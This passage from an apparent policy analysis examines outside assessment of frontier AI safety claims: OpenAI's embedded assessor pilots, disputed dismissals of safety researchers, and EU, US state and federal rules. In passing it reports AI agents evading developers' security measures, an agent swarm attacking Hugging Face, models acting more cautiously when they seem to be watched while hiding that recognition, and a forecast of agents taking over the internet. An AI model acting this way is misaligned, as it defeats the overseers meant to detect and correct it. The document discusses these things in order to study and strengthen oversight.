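OpenAI can also reject people an assessor wants to send. Under Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and may screen for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible because these people will handle unreleased models. A candidate who had publicly criticised OpenAI would be a harder case. If OpenAI called the criticism a conflict of interest, Transluce could escalate the disagreement to OpenAI's executives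 and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but nobody outside OpenAI could overrule the company.

Assigning evaluators at random would not be practical now, because there are few of them and they specialise in different things. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing that several groups be given the same access as a company's own safety employees. A company that invited several groups to examine the same claim could not easily rely on the friendliest group's findings alone. OpenAI has invited several groups but gave each a different task, so their results will provide little check on one another.

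### "Employee-like" access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, promising evaluators "employee-like access". Such access would have been a large change from testing models through an interface.

OpenAI soon published its own principles for safety assessment, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Under these principles, assessors should judge whether the evidence in a safety case is sound, whether teams followed the case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. These questions are similar to those in a functional safety assessment.

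The first contracts, announced in mid-November, are much narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; only authorised staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
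| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single training run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, for six weeks |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also agreed in principle to a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have not yet settled the test's scope.

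thezvi points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That was one of the questions in OpenAI's September document. Transluce hopes to do a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, but it has not finalised the details.

The access is still substantial. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full-time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the Apollo team will see relevant code and training data, records of the models' reasoning and rewards, and versions of the models saved partway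 through training.

But Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. For comparison, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's description in October of the ideal arrangement, in which evaluators have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which it discloses.)

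OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This first trial does not fulfil the September pledge, although limiting access at this stage is reasonable, particularly for a company that has to protect model weights, and an ordinary employee may not see everything either.

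On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrowed scope of the pilot might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has no obvious way to check the reason for a refusal without seeing what OpenAI withheld. Transluce plans to publish a record of its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, which would at least show readers where the gaps are.

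### Who decides what the public learns

Companies have good reason to see a report before publication, because they can correct mistakes and stop an assessor from publishing instructions for an attack. An opinion piece in Financial Express, written by a corporate adviser and investor, makes a useful distinction between correcting facts and controlling conclusions. The author suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should still contain the assessor's conclusion and the reasons for any redaction.

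The OpenAI contracts give assessors partial independence. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

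Under a further condition, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of what Apollo publishes. But an engineer might tell Apollo that a team ignored an alarm from the monitoring system, when the logs are outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo cannot publish it, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

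Transluce controls the wording of its own report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that OpenAI's tests detect deception in the released models but miss it in an internal one, the public report could be accurate and favourable but badly misleading. Roughly 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so internal models may be the ones outsiders most need to know about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report and can act on the findings, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

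Amodei has argued that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. According to NPR, the report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. So evaluators who work with a developer can publish findings that create political trouble for it, but it is hard to know what they have left out.

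### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, after Altman's pledge and before the first contracts, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

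The researchers and the company disagree about why they were fired. In posts reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says that OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR had been his job, and believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

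KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Wang's account that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter did not mention. The company denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It has not publicly described the breach, and METR declined to comment. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people close to the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety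 organisation.

Outsiders can't settle this. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons, and dismissed employees have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal. Both accounts are compatible with some breach of the rules. They differ most on whether the breach was serious and whether it was the real reason for the dismissal.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. In their letter to OpenAI, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. An engineer who does not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest response is to say less to assessors.

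The November contracts make the rules clearer, but if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could hardly use that route to report a problem in confidence. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after the public commitment.

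### Closeness and distance

An assessor who stays outside the company will miss things. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, got a broader set of transcripts only after they visited OpenAI's offices and noticed gaps in the first set. But assessors who spend months in a company's offices make friends there, learn to see problems as their hosts do, and may hope for a job.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training meant to prevent models from scheming. This experience should help it find weaknesses that a newcomer would overlook. But if OpenAI uses the earlier results to support a safety claim, Apollo will have to judge evidence it helped produce. Goodfire's role is more clearly a problem, because its tasks include debugging models and improving their alignment. Under clause 8, an outsider who helps with a design cannot also be its independent assessor. Goodfire's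 work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but someone else should assess the result.

The trade-off does not apply equally to all five dimensions. An assessor with a desk at OpenAI would learn just as much if a central fund paid the salary, an outside body made the appointment and the company could not veto the conclusions. Developers could therefore give up most of their control over funding, the choice of assessor and publication without reducing what the assessor learns. The trade-off mainly concerns personal ties, because they come with access.

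Imposing an assessor may reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment merely satisfies a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. An invited evaluator may get franker answers from engineers who want the help. This is a good reason to keep voluntary collaborations alongside independent assessment, but not to treat the two as equivalent.

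Outside funding and legal authority don't guarantee independence either. The FAA had both, and the House committee still found that its managers had overruled their own technical specialists at Boeing's request. Rotating assessors every few years would help prevent them from becoming loyal to the company they assess. But each new team would need time to learn the company's systems, and few teams are available.

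## Where law and agreements allow self-assessment

Outside assessors work at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies invited them. Most rules that governments had adopted by late 2026 let developers assess their own AI systems, so they would not have required either company to invite outsiders. Some rules also require the developer to publish the result, some require an outside assessor under certain conditions, and very few always require one.

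### Self-assessment inside the company

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for eight listed fields, such as hiring, education and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. For seven of the eight fields, Article 43 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to check that the system meets the requirements.

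Under the EU AI Act's internal control procedure, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product. It first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Authorities can demand the documentation later, but no outsider has to read it before the software goes on sale.

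The procedure also doesn't require the employee who makes these checks to be independent of the people who built the software, whereas IEC 61508 requires this even at SIL 1. The European Commission can later require outside assessment in the seven fields.

These duties have not started yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the eight fields. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

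Anthropic's declaration that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2 falls under a different part of the AI Act, the part on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, attack it in tests, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider may use its own staff for all of this. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to help. The Office has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026.

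### Publishing the self-assessment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on frontier models, requires developers to publish their claims without requiring anyone to check them. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

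The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't require the developer to use any. A company could report that no outsider took part and still comply.

SB 53 nevertheless gives a self-declaration more legal weight than before. A developer that ignores its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a rewording like the one Anthropic made to its CB-2 threshold in May is lawful as long as the company explains it.

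Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement could cover models that customers never see, but the state gets the developer's own assessment of them.

Incident reports could in principle reveal that a declaration was wrong. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for what developers must report. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, later asked experts whether to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include such cases.

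New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks but don't have to hire an auditor. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Outside assessment under certain conditions

The remaining field on the AI Act's list is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. A provider can still assess a biometric system internally if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European standards the Commission has recognised for showing compliance with a law, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, a notified body must assess the system.

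A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products under a particular European law. TÜV Rheinland held this status when it certified PIP's breast implants. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, but a public authority assesses some systems that police or immigration authorities will use.

The notified body gets better access than most AI evaluators have had. It can see the training and test data where it needs them, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. Once it has exhausted other reasonable ways to verify the system, it can also get access to the model, including its parameters. Outside testers of commercial frontier models have rarely had similar white-box access, and the law grants it for a face recognition system but not for a general-purpose model.

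Frontier developers have accepted a conditional duty of their own in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and a company that stays out has to show it by other means. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exemptions:

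- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full risk assessment. The developer has to show, among other things, that the new model does no better on relevant capability benchmarks and introduces no materially different risks.
- The developer could not find a qualified evaluator, despite an early search such as a public call open for 20 working days.

The developer makes the safety comparison itself, so its own assessment can exempt it from an outside evaluation. If the comparison is wrong, the outside evaluator who might have noticed never sees the model. The exemption makes sense for a minor update, and it is hard to use for a developer's most capable model, which by definition scores higher than its predecessors.

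The other exemption depends on the supply of evaluators, which is small. A developer that uses this exemption has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security, but no accreditor certifies that they do, and the developer decides whether an evaluator qualifies.

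### Compulsory outside assessment

The closest link between AI law and functional safety is in the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. It sorts machinery and safety components into three groups:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most machinery | The manufacturer |
| 19 listed kinds, including presses, chainsaws and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
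| Six listed kinds, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

Suppose a factory wants a device that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. If an engineer programs the device with fixed rules, its maker can follow the relevant standards and sign the declaration itself. If the device relies on machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, the maker must have a notified body assess it, whatever standards it has followed. The regulation's reasons include the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data. The same rule applies when a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine.

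The manufacturer can have the notified body examine the design and a specimen, inspect each machine, or approve and monitor the quality system for design and production. The last option resembles TÜV Rheinland's supervision of PIP, except that the notified body may now make unexpected visits.

How the rule applies to a neural network that never changes after it leaves the factory is less clear, because a manufacturer might argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. But the network is just as opaque after training stops, so by the regulation's own reasoning it needs outside assessment about as much as one that keeps learning.

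For frontier models, the clearest example of a compulsory audit is Illinois SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of developers from 2028. According to LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking service, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026 and to give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

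No federal law requires an outside audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their development work. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, also supports it, and in September the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. For now the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden describes a June 2026 framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models. Skadden sees it as continuing the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

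### California's auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither requires a developer to hire them.

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version of March 2025 would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model if a private body had certified it. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and one for going substantially beyond it.

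Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the state standards and made clear that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The software industry group BSA welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill, arguing that a single-state framework was premature and that internal programmes could ensure responsible development without the problems of third-party audits.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), replaces immunity with a much weaker incentive. If somebody sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under the recognised standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have some reason to commission a good audit.

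When the agency sets its criteria, it must consider whether an IVO is competent, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The company can pay the IVO at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out the most direct form of influence, but the company can still hire a different IVO the next year, which creates much the same incentive that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

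Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. SB 813 does not require it to report what it found at any developer.

The companion law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Auditors pay a fee and describe their services, standards and procedures. The state publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. People can report misconduct through the register, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

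AB 1405 is more specific than SB 813 about independence:

- An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially helped to design, develop or operate.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.
- For 12 months after leaving a company, a former employee may not audit work there for which they had material responsibility.
- The report must list the limits of the audit, including gaps in the evidence and access the auditor received.

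Under the first of these rules, Goodfire could not audit changes it had helped make to OpenAI's models. An earlier draft of the employment rule barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The rule now lets them accept a job there as soon as the audit is finished.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's own standards. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but much less with testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. AB 1405 separately requires auditors to have the specialised expertise an audit needs, and accountants' professional standards also require competence.

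The definition of a covered audit may also leave out much of the most important work, because it applies to audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably need to register. An evaluator who measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, as AISI does, might not, because this tests the model's capabilities rather than the developer's compliance. The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, with no general duty to publish it.

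Illinois requires audits but apparently has no state scheme for certifying the auditors. California describes its framework for certifying auditors as the first in the country, but does not require anyone to use them.

### The governor's expert group

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order to speed up their implementation. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency now has to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and finish key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The order also called for expert advice on whether developers should have to host an IVO on site and have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments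 verified.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Its proposals would make the voluntary scheme compulsory. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report's main proposal is that the state would set baseline standards and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

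Several of the recommendations address weaknesses in SB 813. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers no longer chose them. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says that IVOs would need sufficient access to the models and would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers could then no longer keep unfavourable results from the state, though the public might still see only part of them.

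The group also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours, and wants whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former employees. The state could order an immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime.

None of this binds anyone unless the legislature acts. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the recommendations on independent evaluation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on two parts of the package, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

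### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

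1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

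The third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This wording doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the intended performance is safe enough. If a company intends its filter to block 90% of dangerous biology requests and it does, the auditor could report success even if a safe product would need to block 99.9%. In functional safety terms, this is closer to an audit than to an assessment.

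Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, also objects in Fortune that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent review of the assessors' quality.

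Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain business from such requirements. But anyone can check her central point against the accord's clauses, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise reports that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method.

The closest thing to an official answer is the companies' promise in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That could eventually fill the gap, but the audited companies would be writing the standard for their auditors. The accord also states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

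### Proposals for an industry standards body

Before the accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a more formal body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He proposed an American-led organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

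FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that writes rules for those firms, examines them and can fine or expel them. It differs from self-assessment by an industry because the law obliges most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and supervises it. A private AI body without compulsory membership and government supervision would be much weaker, because a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

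Such a body could still help with problems that no single assessor can solve. If it set common thresholds, a reader could compare OpenAI's "High" with another company's equivalent. It could also assign evaluators to companies and pay them from pooled fees, which would remove two of the developer's main ways to influence the result. Whether it would do so depends on who sits on its board, and the founding companies would have an interest in keeping control.

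In September, Elon Musk suggested a different arrangement, in which rival developers would test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wanted "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to join them. Rivals have the necessary skill, which is scarce elsewhere, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But they would also learn about a competitor's unreleased product, and two companies that test each other every few months might come to prefer lenient reports. Giving a rival clause 8 access to training data, internal messages and model weights would also be difficult.

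Others want governments involved from the start. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, has called on nations and AI companies to create standards committees, and that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a model's faults but cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She thinks testing also needs measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a requirement that the company fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities.

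### Who may assess what

| Duty | Who it covers | Who may assess | Who accredits or approves the assessor | What becomes public | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: internal control | Providers of high-risk systems in seven listed fields | The provider | Nobody | Entry in an EU database for most systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: biometrics | Providers of high-risk biometric systems | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | A national authority | Entry in an EU database for most systems | 2 December 2027 |
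| EU Machinery Regulation: self-evolving safety components | Manufacturers | A notified body | A national authority | Declaration of conformity with the product | 20 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The developer and outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Nobody | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | August 2025; enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
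| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | Nobody | Safety framework and a report on each new model | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The developer | Nobody | Safety framework | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | An outside auditor, every year | Apparently no state scheme | Safety framework | Audits from 2028 |
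| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status; developers only if they choose | An IVO | Government Operations Agency | Criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI | A registered auditor | The same agency registers auditors without endorsing them | Register entry, but not the audit report | 1 January 2029 |
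| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Nobody | No stated duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 |

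## Should independent assessment of AI safety claims be required?

The signatories of the White House accord called its controls and audits critical to a safe future, whether or not anyone requires them, as quoted in The Western Journal. They therefore accept that outside assessment has value, but whether the law should require it remains open.

The argument for compulsion has five premises:

1. A false safety claim about a frontier model could cause very large harm, mostly to people outside the company.
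2. Developers have reasons to judge their own models leniently.
3. Outsiders cannot check published claims without access that only the developer can give.
4. Competent assessors with that access would catch errors that matter.
5. The gain from catching those errors exceeds the cost of the assessments.

If all five hold, independent assessment is worth having. The reason to make it compulsory is that the developer bears the cost and delay while most of the benefit goes to others, so a developer who is free to choose will tend to buy too little assessment.

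### How large the harm is and who bears it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Sceptics can reply that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, and that some of the people who predict one sell the technology. Rules for a harm nobody has seen may also target the wrong thing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes much the same point about 2023 and 2024. He cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic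 therefore supported only transparency laws at first. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview showed about cyberattacks.

His forecast may well be wrong, but the premise holds as long as there is a real chance of catastrophe. Developers assume there is one in their own frameworks. Anthropic defined its CB-2 threshold by consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, which it would hardly have done if it considered them far-fetched.

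A harder objection is that courts can make developers pay for the damage they cause. If they do, the harm no longer falls only on outsiders, and a prudent company will hire assessors without being required to. This works for moderate losses, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and some insurers already exclude AI-related harms (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Amodei's November essay calls for regulation in addition to liability, and for companies to remain liable even when they comply with the regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages and agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

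### Lenient judgement and the case for self-policing

The developers who decide when a model is too dangerous to release also want to release capable models quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Safety reviews can also fail without anyone acting in bad faith, because members of close teams tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

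Developers sometimes make declarations against their own interest, which is the best evidence against this premise. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended behaviour. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These cases show that developers are not always lenient, but not how often they have given themselves the benefit of the doubt, because outsiders rarely see the borderline decisions.

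The American administration trusts the companies more. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters after the accord, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

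There is a serious case for self-regulation. The companies know their systems best, a disaster could ruin them, and they can change a safety rule in days, whereas a legislature may take years. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing in September that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with regulation because passing laws can take time. Trump has also argued that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up.

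But self-policing works only if every leading company does it. Amodei welcomed the accord, but he argues that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. By the end of November, he was warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

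Anthropic's plans show how competition can limit voluntary caution. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter trial is understandable, since a company that waits three months alone may lose ground to its rivals, but it suggests that voluntary measures will fall short of what even their supporters consider necessary.

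The argument about China is mainly against delay. Amodei's answer is to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thinks would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be more careful. If chips or equipment still get through, delay becomes riskier, but a short assessment that runs alongside a company's own tests would still add very little.

### Access and secrets

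Outsiders can find some faults in a public model, but they cannot see which tests the developer dropped or what the developer runs internally. Few dispute this, though people disagree about whether giving outsiders access is too dangerous.

Every assessor is another person who could leak confidential information, and leaked model weights cannot be recovered. An assessment could therefore cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting training data and weights.

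Sharing sensitive information with assessors carries a real risk, but companies already share it with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues note. Assessors don't need their own copy of a model's weights, and much of the most useful evidence isn't in files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He compares giving an auditor a million documents to giving them nothing, according to Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

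Limiting an assessor to the "minimum necessary" access is a reasonable security rule if the assessor has a say in what is necessary. If the developer alone decides, that also limits which faults the assessor can find.

### Whether assessors would catch errors that matter

The hardest objection to this premise is that the science is too immature to certify anything. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

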